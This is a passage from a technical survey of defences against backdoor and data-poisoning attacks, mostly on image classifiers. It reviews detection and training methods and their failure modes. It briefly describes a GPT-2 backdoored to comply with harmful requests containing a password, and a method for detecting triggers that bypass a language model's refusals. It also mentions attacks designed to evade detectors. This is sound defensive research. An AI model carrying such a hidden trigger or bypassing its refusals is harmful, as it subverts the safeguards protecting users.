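A backdoor attack can succeed if the network learns the trigger by the end of training, even if it doesn't do so in the first few epochs. Li and colleagues nonetheless regard fast learning as a fundamental requirement of success. Their loss curves, plotted at ρ = 10%, don't show how early the network learns the trigger at 0.5%, where four of six attacks already succeeded almost every time.

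In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested ABL at a lower ρ, letting it isolate 5% of the training images. Against a patch on CIFAR-10, it found 95% of the poisoned images at ρ = 5% but only 2% at ρ = 0.3%. That 2% is about three of the 150 poisoned images, fewer than the seven or eight expected from choosing 5% of the dataset at random. Without a defence, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time at the lower ratio. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the share of poisoned images ABL found fell from 99% to 43%.

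A likely reason is that the trigger rarely appears early in training. With batches of 128 images and a ρ of 0.3%, only about a third of the batches contain a poisoned image. Common patterns in the clean data appear in every batch, so the network can learn them first.

Datamodels might do better in this case, because 150 images that together produce a 99% success rate must have a large average effect. However, Khaddaj and colleagues did not test any ρ below 1.5%.

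ABL can detect poisoned images with correct labels, but it failed when fewer images were poisoned. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, it found 93% of the poisoned images at ρ = 5% but only 1% at ρ = 0.3%, where the attack still succeeded 70% of the time. Correct labels are a greater problem for defences that first learn features without labels and then distrust examples whose labels are hard to fit. In the same tests at ρ = 5%, one such defence flagged 99% of the images with a patch and a false label but only 30% of the correctly labelled poisoned images. It flagged about half of the clean images in both cases, so with correct labels it did worse than flagging images at random. Guo and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade detection, and ABL found none of its poisoned examples.

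Even at ρ = 10%, the outcome depends on the network and dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, retested ABL and measured these attack success rates after the defence:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Blended | 10.3% | 6.6% | 99.99% |
| WaNet | 4.1% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
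| A different trigger for each image | 9.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

ABL still worked here even though each image had its own trigger pattern. Its failures against Blended and WaNet do not steadily increase or decrease with network size. A defender therefore cannot assume from one successful test that the trigger will be learned early in another setting.

Attacks with the same ρ can also progress differently during training. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked how much information a network's last hidden layer retained about its inputs. Under BadNets, the network learned the poisoned images early but continued to represent their original content as well as the trigger. By this measure, the conspicuous BadNets patch blended into the model better than many barely visible triggers.

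Zhao and Wressnegger's own defence, HARVEY, makes the early difference larger by deliberately training a network to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else:

1. Train a network on all the data for 20 epochs and select the half of the examples that it fits best.
2. Train a new network on that half and make it unlearn the other half. Use the result to select a purer set of suspicious examples, and repeat.
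3. Re-examine the final suspicious set with the network from the first round, which can still recognise clean images of the target class, and return those images to the clean set.
4. Train a final network from scratch on the clean set.

Across six attacks and the three combinations of dataset and network in the table, HARVEY reduced every attack success rate to below 2% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. It also removed some clean images, which made up about a third of all the images it removed with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The main tests used a ρ of 10%, except for the clean-label attack, so they do not show whether the first step would find enough poisoned examples at 0.3%.

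Guo and colleagues address the low-ρ case by combining two tests that use ten trusted images per class. The first keeps a training image only if its features are closer to the trusted images of its labeled class than to those of any other class, with a correction that stops one class from absorbing most of the images. This works when the network learns the real task first. The second measures how far each training image is from the trusted images of its class and makes the network unlearn the training images that are far away. This works when the trigger produces a separate group.

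Together, the tests found between 85% and 100% of the poisoned images across three attacks, two datasets and both values of ρ, and the attack success rate stayed below 2%. Against the patch at ρ = 5%, reducing the trusted sample from ten images per class to one left the attack success rate at 1% but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 87%.

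## Inspecting and reducing a model's sensitivity to its input

A defender can measure how a trained model reacts to small changes in its input, even without the training data. A backdoored model has to change its answer completely when a small trigger appears, so it should be unusually sensitive in the trigger's direction. People who train their own models can penalise such sensitivity during training.

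### Why the trigger shows in the input Hessian

The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most as the input changes. Earlier researchers had looked for backdoors in the Hessian with respect to the model's weights. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) argues that the trigger shows clearly in the input Hessian but hardly at all in the weight Hessian.

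The reason is clear in a linear model with squared loss. The weight Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs, so it doesn't depend on the labels or on what the model learned from them. The input Hessian is ββᵀ, where β is the vector of learned weights, so it depends only on what the model learned.

Suppose again that clean data have variance 1 in their widest direction and 0.001 along the trigger, with ρ = 0.05 and α = 0.5. Suppose also that the widest direction separates the two classes, whose centres lie one unit from the midpoint. The weight Hessian then has a value of about 2 along the class direction and about 0.013 along the trigger. But the trigger is short, so the model needs a large weight on it to change the label. With plentiful data, the formula from *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* gives a weight of 2.7 on the trigger and 0.5 on the class direction. The input Hessian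 contains the squares of these weights, about 7.6 and 0.2, so its largest value is along the trigger.

Granziol and Flynn make a similar argument for classifiers. If the trigger cuts the probability of the correct class from nearly 1 to 0.01, the loss rises by about 4.6. If the gradient is initially close to zero, the curvature has to account for this rise, so the eigenvalue along the trigger must be about 2 × 4.6/α², where α is the trigger's strength. That is 2.3 for a trigger of strength 2 but only 0.09 for one of strength 10. A weaker trigger should therefore be easier to detect from the curvature than a stronger one.

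They tested this on MNIST with a softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to several classes. They put a four-pixel mark on 10% of the images of other digits and relabelled them as zeros. Clean accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 88.2% for a model trained on clean data, and the attack worked on 79.8% of the test images that both models classified correctly. The top eigenvector of the input Hessian, displayed as an image, showed the mark. The second eigenvector looked identical to the clean model's top eigenvector.

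A separate experiment supports the negative half of the argument. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) trained a network of about 12,500 weights on small clean digits, then trained it further to add a backdoor and compared the weights before and after. The weight Hessian had 90% of its total curvature in 127 eigenvectors, but the change that produced the backdoor lay mostly in the flat directions outside them.

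### Predicting the response to a triggered input

Granziol and Flynn also calculate how strongly a poisoned linear model responds to the trigger. Their clean data are pure noise, with variance 1 in every direction and labels of +1 and −1 that have nothing to do with the inputs. Without the trigger, the model therefore assigns either label half the time. The dimension ratio κ is again fixed. With no regularisation and κ below 1, the output on a triggered input has a bell-shaped distribution with

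- mean = 2ρα² / (1 + ρα²)
- variance = κ/(1 − κ) × [1 + ρ((1 + ρα²/κ)/(1 + ρα²)² − 1)]

The attack succeeds when the output is positive. With α = 4 and κ = 0.3, the output at ρ = 0.01 has a mean of 0.276 and a standard deviation of 0.655, so the predicted success rate is about 66%. At ρ = 0.05, the mean is 0.889 and the standard deviation is 0.657, so the predicted rate is about 91%. In practice, success also rose steeply at first and then levelled off as ρ grew.

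The factor of 2 in the May 2025 version's formula for the mean appears to be a mistake. As the trigger grows, the output given by the formula approaches 2, although every poisoned example has the label 1. The proof drops a term by assuming that the original labels balance, but the poisoned examples all come from one class. If the two class centres coincide, the formula in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, which Flynn co-wrote, gives half this mean. With the smaller mean, the success rates are about 58% and 75%. The curve keeps its shape, but the attack needs more poisoned examples to reach a given rate.

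The same calculation shows how much data the detector needs. At κ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.05, using the smaller mean, only about 3% of the squared length of β lies along the trigger. The rest is random error, so the top eigenvector would look like noise even though the attack usually works. At MNIST's κ of about 0.013, the trigger's share is about 49%.

### Removing the trigger's direction from incoming images

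An appendix to Granziol and Flynn's paper turns the top eigenvector into a simple repair that needs no retraining:

1. Average the loss over a sample of images and find the input directions in which it curves most. The Lanczos algorithm, a standard numerical method, does this with repeated gradient calculations and never has to write out the whole matrix.
2. Display the top eigenvector u as an image. If a few pixels are far brighter than the rest, they may be the trigger.
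3. From each incoming image x, subtract the part that lies along u, which leaves x − (uᵀx)u.
4. Classify the altered image.

If a trigger shifts every image by the same vector, step 3 removes the shift completely when u has exactly the right direction. A variant instead blurs the image around the brightest pixels of u. With ten such pixels on MNIST, 86.8% of the triggered images received the same answer as from a clean model. The blur did no harm to clean images that the backdoored model had classified correctly. Subtraction also removed much of the trigger's effect with little damage when the correction was small.

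Granziol and Flynn call this a toy example, and MNIST suits the method because a defender can alter the dark corners of its images without losing anything that identifies the digit. The method also lacks a rule for deciding whether an eigenvector is suspicious. In the appendix, they compare the backdoored model with a clean one, which a defender wouldn't have, and only suggest possible thresholds.

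The detector became less reliable on larger problems. On CIFAR-10, the trigger disappeared from the top eigenvector at values of ρ where the attack still worked well, and on ImageNet the eigenvectors located it even less precisely. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to comply with harmful requests that contained a password. They ranked tokens, the word fragments that the model reads, by their size in the top eigenvector. The five parts of the password all ranked below 30,000th in the clean model and rose to between 57th and 97th in the backdoored one. But someone without the clean model to compare against would see dozens of unrelated tokens first, the largest about 40 times the size of any part of the password.

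*ToxScreen* (2026) uses a related test on language models. It measures how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to a request, then takes a mixed second derivative to measure how changes in the input alter each weight's influence on that response. This derivative is large for requests the model refuses. Under the paper's hypothesis, a trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so a candidate phrase is suspicious if it makes the derivative drop sharply. Unlike the top-eigenvector method, this test starts from a list of candidate phrases.

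### Poisoned examples as a tight cluster

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) offers an explanation, based on kernel regression, for why the trigger can vanish from the input Hessian while the attack still works. For a common choice of kernel, a training example's influence at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far that influence reaches.

The poisoned examples are a tight cluster at one point, far enough from the clean data that only the cluster affects predictions nearby. Its influence at its own centre is the gain, S = ρ/(r + ρ), where r is the strength of the regularisation. The gain is 0.5 when ρ equals r and approaches 1 as ρ grows. A triggered input at distance d from the cluster then has

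- effect on the prediction = S × exp(−d²/2ℓ²)
- curvature = (d²/ℓ⁴) × effect²

At any fixed distance, curvature grows with the square of the effect. If r = 0.01 and the attacker cuts ρ from 1% to 0.1%, the effect falls to about a fifth but the curvature falls to about a thirtieth. The trigger's curvature can then fall below the ordinary curvature of the clean data while the backdoor still has some effect.

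Distance matters even more. With a gain of 0.5 and a length scale of 1:

| Distance from the cluster | Effect on the prediction | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |

As the distance falls from 1 to 0.1, the effect rises from 0.30 to 0.50 while the curvature falls about 37-fold. The curvature in this formula is the square of the prediction's slope. The cluster raises the prediction like a smooth hill, which is steep on its sides and nearly level at its summit. Granziol calls the summit the near-clone regime, because a triggered input there is almost a copy of the poisoned examples. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so this regime exists only for nonlinear models.

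The paper describes attacks in this regime as provably undetectable by spectral methods, which is broader than what the theorem proves. The full Hessian of the squared loss has a second term, the prediction error times the curvature of the prediction. At the summit this term is generally not zero, but it is equal in every direction, so it would not point to the trigger. The theorem also applies to curvature at the triggered input, which a defender normally does not have. Clean images might lie on the hillside, where the cluster is visible, or so far away that they show no curvature either, as at distance 3 in the table.

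### Feature collapse toward the target class

The near-clone regime matters in practice only if real networks place triggered inputs close to the poisoned examples. Granziol expects them to because of neural collapse: networks trained to almost zero error tend to give all examples of a class nearly the same feature vector. Poisoned examples have the target label, so training should pull their feature vectors toward that class's.

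In a CIFAR-10 network with ρ = 0.01, the average feature vector of clean images from each non-target class was between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the target class's average. When Granziol added the trigger to images from those classes, the distance fell to between 1.1 and 1.8. The target class had a spread of 2.2, so the triggered images had moved well inside it. They were also less spread out than clean images from their original classes.

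This supports the claim that the feature vectors collapse, but it doesn't show that the curvature vanishes. The theory requires the distance between them to be small compared with ℓ, which the paper doesn't measure for the network. The curvature in input space also depends on how strongly the features respond to changes in the pixels. If a small change in the pixels moves the features a long way, the input Hessian can stay large even when the feature vectors nearly coincide. A trigger that moves an image several units through feature space shows that the network is this sensitive somewhere along the path.

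The collapse may also be incomplete. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) found that backdoored models never collapsed more than comparable clean ones, and concluded that triggers weaken neural collapse. Both findings can be true if triggered images join the target class but remain a distinct group within it. This would also explain why spectral signatures in feature space can still detect them.

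### Penalising sensitivity during training

A defender who controls the training can try to prevent the sensitivity instead of looking for it afterwards. Granziol adds a gradient penalty, so that training minimises

loss + (γ/2) × (squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input)

Each training step first computes how sensitive the loss is to each pixel, then adjusts the weights to reduce both the loss and these sensitivities. The penalty is the sum of the squared sensitivities, so reducing the largest ones lowers it most. Reducing a sensitivity from 10 to 9 lowers the sum by 19, while reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1. A backdoor relies on a steep response to a small trigger, so the penalty most strongly reduces sensitivity in the trigger's direction.

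The paper states this as a theorem in which sensitivity along such a direction shrinks exponentially during training. But the proof accounts for only the penalty's part of each update. The ordinary loss increases this sensitivity as long as the network can reduce its error on the poisoned examples by responding to the trigger. The final sensitivity depends on the balance between the two effects, which the theorem doesn't establish.

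In the kernel model, the penalty acts roughly like a longer length scale, which gives the clean examples more influence over the output on triggered inputs. This explains the penalty's effect better than Granziol's argument that it makes the near-clone regime harder to reach. That regime requires d to be much smaller than ℓ, so a larger ℓ makes it easier to reach. Suppose 99% of the training examples lie at one point with the label −1, and the poisoned 1% lie three units away with the label +1. With r = 0.01, the output on a triggered input is 0.49 when ℓ = 1, 0.02 when ℓ = 3 and −0.22 when ℓ = 4, where it has the same sign as the clean label. The output on clean inputs stays within 0.02 of −1.

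The same smoothing can also reduce accuracy. Granziol proves for kernel regression that a larger γ lowers the effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how many independent patterns the model can fit, and raises its error on the training data. A model that cannot change its answer sharply in response to a trigger also cannot respond sharply to a small genuine detail. The theorem covers only training error, so it does not rule out that some smoothing improves accuracy on new images. In Granziol's tests on networks, however, a larger penalty always reduced test accuracy.

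On CIFAR-10, the penalty also made surviving backdoors easier to see. At ρ = 0.02 without the penalty, the trigger best matched the second eigenvector, with an overlap of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the penalty at γ = 10,000, it matched the top eigenvector with an overlap of 0.95. In other runs the best match was the second or third eigenvector, so a defender should examine several. A warped trigger like WaNet's left a visible grid pattern in the top eigenvector, even at ρ = 0.001.

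### The difference from ridge regularisation

Ridge regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights, seems to promise the same protection. In a linear model it is the same thing, because the slope of the output is the weight vector. The two differ in nonlinear models. Take a slow pattern and a fast one, of frequencies 0.1 and 3, and suppose that a kernel with r = 0.1 would fit 91% of each. In Granziol's formula, a gradient penalty of γ = 1 leaves 90% of the slow pattern but only 10% of the fast one. Raising r by 1 instead leaves 48% of both. (The paper calls the gradient penalty a high-pass filter, but the low frequencies are the ones that pass.)

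Granziol and Flynn found that ridge regularisation can help the attacker. In the earlier example with α = 4, κ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.05, setting the ridge strength to 1, the variance of the clean data, reduces the average response to the trigger by 39% and the random variation in the output by 59%. With the corrected mean, the success rate therefore rises from 75% to 84%. The response to the trigger falls less because the poisoned examples add variance along the trigger, and ridge regularisation shrinks weights least where the data vary most.

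The same tendency appeared on CIFAR-10. Weaker weight decay (the usual form of ridge regularisation in networks) made the attack less successful when there were few poisoned examples and the learning rate was normal. Lowering the learning rate from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the success rate from 77% to 2% at ρ = 0.1%, but only from 90% to 71% at ρ = 0.3%, and it lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

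This is consistent with Cinà and colleagues' finding that strong regularisation could stop linear classifiers from learning a backdoor. Their data contained real classes, so a triggered image also carried evidence for its true label, which the trigger had to overcome. Granziol and Flynn's model has no such evidence, and it has no low-variance directions, where regularisation weakens a trigger most. A defender therefore cannot assume that ordinary regularisation helps, and should use a test trigger to measure the attack success rate at several regularisation strengths.

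### Evidence from adversarial training

Adversarial training is closely related to the gradient penalty. At each step it looks for a small change to a training image that worsens the model's answer, then trains the model on the altered image. When the changes are very small and limited in length, this amounts to penalising the length of the input gradient, whereas Granziol penalises the squared length.

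*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) compared ordinary and adversarial training on poisoned data. With ordinary training, the network learned the backdoor almost perfectly at every level of poisoning from 5% upward, while adversarial training kept the attack success rate at 5% or less. The adversarially trained network's error on the training set rose from 2% without poisoning to 33% at the highest level, apparently because it had not learned the poisoned examples. A defender could notice such a high training error.

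The protection depends on the kind of input change the model is trained to resist. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that training against spatial changes to the image gave notable protection from patch triggers, but they needed a combination of methods for satisfactory results across different attacks. A penalty on sensitivity to small changes in pixel values may do little against a trigger that makes a large change.

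### Accuracy, training time and the claim of immunity

Granziol combined the gradient penalty with data augmentation, which here meant random crops and flips of the training images. Augmentation alone did not stop the backdoor, but with the penalty it forced the attacker to use a much higher ρ. These are the results for a 110-layer ResNet at ρ = 0.02:

| Penalty γ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
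|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The paper concludes that the combination produces "the first known neural networks which are immune to data poisoning". Only one of the six results comes close to immunity, with an attack success rate of 6.6% after 90 epochs with the strongest penalty. A network without a backdoor that had 75% accuracy and spread its errors evenly over ten classes would put about 3% of other images in the target class, so little of the backdoor remained. But training for 450 epochs with the same penalty raised the attack success rate to 70.7%, while accuracy rose by only about four points.

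The paper also recommends longer training to recover the lost accuracy, but the table gives this limited support. The strongest penalty with 450 epochs has almost the same accuracy and attack success rate as the middle penalty with 90, so training five times as long gained nothing over using the middle penalty. However, the middle penalty with 450 epochs has 1.4 points more accuracy than the weakest with 90, at the same attack success rate.

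The way the attack worked may explain part of the increase with longer training. The attacker controlled the training process and, in every epoch, added the trigger to a fresh random 2% of the images outside the target class. About 84% of those images had carried the trigger at least once after 90 epochs, and practically all of them had after 450. An attacker who can only poison a fixed dataset would not get this variety. Even so, the reversal shows that the defence depends on training time, so a developer who continues training a protected network to improve its accuracy would need to test it for backdoors again.

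## Detecting triggered inputs when the model is in use

Input detection leaves the backdoor in the model, but the backdoor does no harm if the detector stops every input that carries the trigger. The defender may have a small sample of clean inputs but has no example of a triggered one. The detector scores each input and raises an alarm if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. A false alarm blocks a clean input, and a miss lets a triggered one through.

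### Blending the input with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned the attacker's main advantage, a trigger that works on almost any image, into a test based on blending. It has four steps:

1. Blend the incoming image with each of 100 randomly chosen clean images.
2. Run the network on every blend and record the probability it gives to each class.
3. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p. This is 0 bits when the network is certain and 3.3 bits when it gives ten classes equal probability.
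4. Average the 100 entropies, and raise an alarm if the average is unusually low.

The defender calculates this average for many clean images, fits a bell curve to the results and sets the threshold at the point with, say, 1% of the curve below it.

Gao and colleagues describe a test of whether the predicted class changes from blend to blend, but the formula in step 3 measures how unsure the network is about each blend separately. If the network confidently gave every blend of a clean image a different class, the score would still be close to zero and STRIP would raise a false alarm. Clean MNIST images averaged only 0.196 bits, which leaves little room for triggered images to score lower. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, STRIP missed 1.85% of the MNIST images with a square trigger. It missed none of the triggered images in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

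The bell curve also fits poorly far from its centre. For a false-alarm rate of 0.05% on MNIST, it gives a negative threshold, which no input's entropy can fall below because entropy is never negative.

STRIP assumes that the trigger dominates everything else in the picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is ineffective against triggers that work only on images from certain classes. Subtle triggers that cover the whole image are a bigger problem. Later researchers found that STRIP did no better than guessing against WaNet's slight warp, probably because blending in another picture obscures the warp. STRIP is still one of the three defences most often used for comparison in the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed.

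### Amplifying the pixels

STRIP needs the network's probabilities, but some web services return only a label. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests images using only labels. It makes five copies of an image, multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum brightness. The score is the fraction of copies that keep the original label, such as 0.8 for four out of five, and a high score suggests that the image contains a trigger.

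The reasoning is that a brighter trigger usually works at least as well as a faint one, which fits Lin and colleagues' measurements with mismatched triggers. Multiplying every pixel value strengthens the trigger even though the defender doesn't know where it is, but it soon makes an ordinary image unrecognisable.

Guo and colleagues support this with a theorem about a kernel method. They prove that as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones, a triggered image keeps the target label however much the defender amplifies it. This limit corresponds to a ρ of 50%, but the experiments mostly used 5% to 10%. The proof also assumes that pixel values can grow without limit, which isn't true of real images. The theorem therefore supports the test only weakly, and the evidence for the test is mainly observational.

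The limit on brightness causes errors in practice. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that amplification leaves black pixels black and white pixels white, so a clean image that is mostly black and white keeps its label and looks suspicious. In a triggered image, amplification can turn large areas white and hide a white trigger.

In tests by Guo and colleagues, SCALE-UP did far better than STRIP on whole-image triggers. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 92.5% and STRIP had 47.5%, where guessing would give 50%. SCALE-UP used 100 clean images per class in this test to correct for classes whose images naturally keep their labels, but a version without any clean images still reached 91.8%. Guo and colleagues warn that the method can fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and traffic signs, perhaps because the network fits the clean images so closely that they keep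 their labels too.

### Amplifying the model

Hou and colleagues avoid the brightness limit by leaving the image alone and changing the network. Their method works on batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network and then multiply and shift them by learned amounts. The defender needs full access to the model and 100 clean images:

1. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, multiply these learned amounts by 1.5 in one more layer at a time. Stop when the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of the clean images.
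2. Make five altered networks, the first with that number of amplified layers and each of the others with one more than the last.
3. Average the probability that the five networks give to the label the original network chose. Raise an alarm if the average is above 0.9.

Their theorem assumes that the features inside the network follow a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. According to the theorem, amplifying a layer can make these features arbitrarily large, and once they exceed some size, the rest of a backdoored network assigns every input to the target class. Amplification then changes the label of a clean image from another class but not that of a triggered image, which the network already assigned to the target class.

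Taken literally, the theorem implies that clean images of the target class would also keep their label and so be wrongly flagged. Experiments partly confirmed this. On CIFAR-10 with WaNet, the method wrongly flagged 69% of clean images from the target class but only 8% of those from other classes. With Blended, the figures were 18% and 3%. With BadNets, they were 0.2% and 2%, so clean images of the target class lost their label there despite the theorem. Hou and colleagues found that the altered networks tended to move such images into classes that are hard to learn. They had not expected this and leave it to future work.

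SCALE-UP was worse in this respect. Against the BadNets attack, it raised false alarms on 73% of images from the target class and 29% of other images. If the target class is "speed limit", a detector with this error rate would reject most genuine speed-limit signs.

### A threshold that limits false alarms

None of these three methods came with a proven limit on false alarms for a finite clean sample. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives one that works with almost any score. It sets the threshold using conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that rank a new case against past cases and so need no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

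Suppose a defender has 999 clean inputs that were not used to build the score, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. Higher scores are more suspicious.

1. Calculate the 999 scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Use the 950th as the threshold.
3. Raise an alarm when a new input scores higher than that.

If a new clean input comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It causes an alarm only if it ranks in the top 50, so the chance of a false alarm is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This holds for any continuous score, even one that detects triggers poorly.

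However, the 5% is an average over all the clean samples the defender might have drawn. For any one sample, the true rate is usually between about 3.7% and 6.4%, and it exceeds 5% nearly half the time.

Xian and colleagues therefore use a stricter rule. They choose a small probability δ that the calibration fails, and add a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the share of clean scores that the threshold must exceed, where n is the number of clean inputs. With n = 999 and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.043, so the threshold must exceed 99.3% of the clean scores instead of 95%. This sets it at the 992nd lowest of the 999 scores. The defender can then be at least 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%.

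A threshold at the 992nd score makes the detector much less sensitive, with an average false-alarm rate of only 0.8%. Much of this caution is unnecessary, because the margin comes from an inequality that covers every possible threshold at once, and the defender uses only one. A direct calculation with the binomial distribution gives the same 95% confidence at the 961st score, where the average false-alarm rate is 3.9%.

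At these settings, the stricter rule also needs at least 738 clean inputs. With fewer, the margin is more than five percentage points and the guarantee no longer applies. Hou and colleagues use 100 images, which would be too few.

### Measuring distance in standard deviations

The score that Xian and colleagues recommend is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the clean average in units of the clean data's own spread. For a feature vector z, a clean average μ and a clean covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

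(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This divides the input's distance from the average along each eigenvector of Σ by the standard deviation in that direction, then squares the results and adds them up.

Suppose a trigger shifts the features by 0.5. In a direction where clean data have a standard deviation of 0.1, the shift is five standard deviations and raises the squared distance by 25 on average. In a direction where the standard deviation is 2, the same shift is a quarter of a standard deviation and raises the squared distance by only 0.06. The score is therefore most sensitive in the low-variance directions, where Wang and colleagues found that a trigger of a given strength works best. An attacker who moves the trigger to a high-variance direction to avoid detection needs a stronger trigger for the backdoor to work.

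Xian and colleagues derive the score from the best possible detector for a simple case, where clean data follow a bell curve and the defender knows the trigger. That detector compares how likely the input is with and without the trigger's shift, which amounts to measuring how far the input lies in the trigger's direction. They also prove that, for a linear classifier, the most effective trigger of a given length points along the classifier's weights, so a defender could read its direction from the model. This assumes the attacker chose the best trigger for the finished classifier, and they have no equivalent result for deep networks.

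The practical score doesn't use the trigger's direction, which can make it much less sensitive. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions. If clean features are normally distributed, their squared distance averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and a trigger that shifts the features by five standard deviations adds only 25 to that average. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the score would catch only about a fifth of these shifted inputs, while a detector that used the direction would catch practically all of them. The score works much better than this in experiments, presumably because real triggers move the features further or in several directions at once.

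Σ is also hard to estimate. In one test, the features had 4,096 dimensions but the defender had only 1,000 clean inputs, so the estimate of Σ had no inverse. Xian and colleagues solve this with shrinkage, which replaces each variance with a weighted average of itself and the mean variance over all directions. They weight the two equally in most image tests.

But shrinkage weakens the score in the directions where triggers are most effective. If the two directions in the example were the only ones, the mean variance would be about 2, and giving it and each direction's own variance equal weight would raise the smaller variance from 0.01 to about 1. The shift of 0.5 would then count as half a standard deviation instead of five. In Xian and colleagues' results on traffic signs, the AUROC for a clean-label attack rose from 71% to 83% when they cut the weight on the mean variance from 60% to 30%.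 This suggests that the amount of shrinkage matters, although they report that it makes little difference.

They also use the same clean inputs to estimate μ and Σ and to set the threshold. A sample lies closer to its own average than new data do, so this could produce more false alarms than the theorem allows. They limit this by choosing an amount of shrinkage at which scores from two parts of the sample look alike. It would be simpler to estimate μ and Σ from one part and set the threshold with the other. The measured false-alarm rates still agreed with the bound for all ten image attacks.

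The table compares the AUROC of the four methods on CIFAR-10. STRIP appears twice because the two groups tested it separately, with different implementations of the attacks.

| Method | Tested by | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Hou and colleagues | 93% | 45% | 47% |
| SCALE-UP | Hou and colleagues | 96% | 64% | 67% |
| Amplified model | Hou and colleagues | 100% | 99.8% | 98% |
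| STRIP | Xian and colleagues | 100% | 61% | 39% |
| Mahalanobis with shrinkage | Xian and colleagues | 100% | 96% | 93% |

Some of these results depend heavily on the test. SCALE-UP's AUROC for WaNet was 67% here but 92.5% in its developers' own tests. STRIP likewise separated clean images perfectly from images with a Blended trigger in its original tests, but both later groups found that it did poorly on this trigger. The original tests used a small eight-layer network, while the later groups used ResNet-18.

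### The missing guarantee

Limiting a detector's false alarms does not limit how many triggered inputs it misses. A detector that ignores the input and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it misses 95% of triggered inputs. Xian and colleagues state that nobody can prove a detection rate without assuming something about the triggered inputs, because the defender doesn't know their distribution.

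AUROC doesn't provide the missing information, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would be useless in practice. Suppose the scores of clean and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 93%, like WaNet's in the table, then means that a detector that falsely flags 5% of clean inputs catches only about two thirds of the triggered ones.

Even the limit on false alarms can be less useful than it looks. It applies to clean inputs as a whole, so with ten equally common classes, a 5% rate could mean rejecting half of one class and none of the others. The results for clean images of the target class show that false alarms can concentrate in one class. If only one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a 5% rate also produces about 500 false alarms for each triggered input, and someone has to decide what to do with them.

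The guarantee also holds only if future clean inputs resemble the calibration sample. For example, a detector calibrated on summer camera images may raise many more false alarms in winter.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can also fool a backdoored model with an adversarial example, an input with small changes that cause a mistake without any trigger. A detector that looks only for triggers may miss these examples.

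### Trigger strength and poisoning ratio

Detection can work well even when the trigger is faint, as long as the backdoor works. Gao and colleagues trained and tested models with triggers of different transparency, using the detection method STRIP with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. STRIP missed none of the triggered images at transparencies from 50% to 80%. At 90%, where the trigger was almost invisible, it missed 0.1%, while the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. In another test, most of the triggered images that STRIP missed had also failed to activate the backdoor.

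The poisoning ratio has a similarly small effect:

- **SCALE-UP.** At ρ = 0.4%, the attack succeeded less than 70% of the time. The AUROC was above 95% for the triggered images that fooled the network and above 80% for all triggered images.
- **Amplified model.** The AUROC stayed above 98% as ρ varied from 2% to 10%.
- **Mahalanobis with shrinkage.** As ρ fell from 5% to 0.3%, the AUROC stayed at 99% for BadNets and 96% for Blended but dropped from 94% to 88% for WaNet.

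Anti-backdoor learning, which looks for poisoned examples early in training, missed most of them at ρ = 0.3%. An input detector examines the finished model. If the backdoor works, the trigger has a measurable effect on that model, regardless of how many poisoned examples were in the training data.

Attackers who know the detector can design backdoors that are harder to detect. In the developers' own tests, such backdoors lowered the AUROC to 47% for SCALE-UP and to 82% for both the amplified model and the Mahalanobis score.

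### Language models and agents

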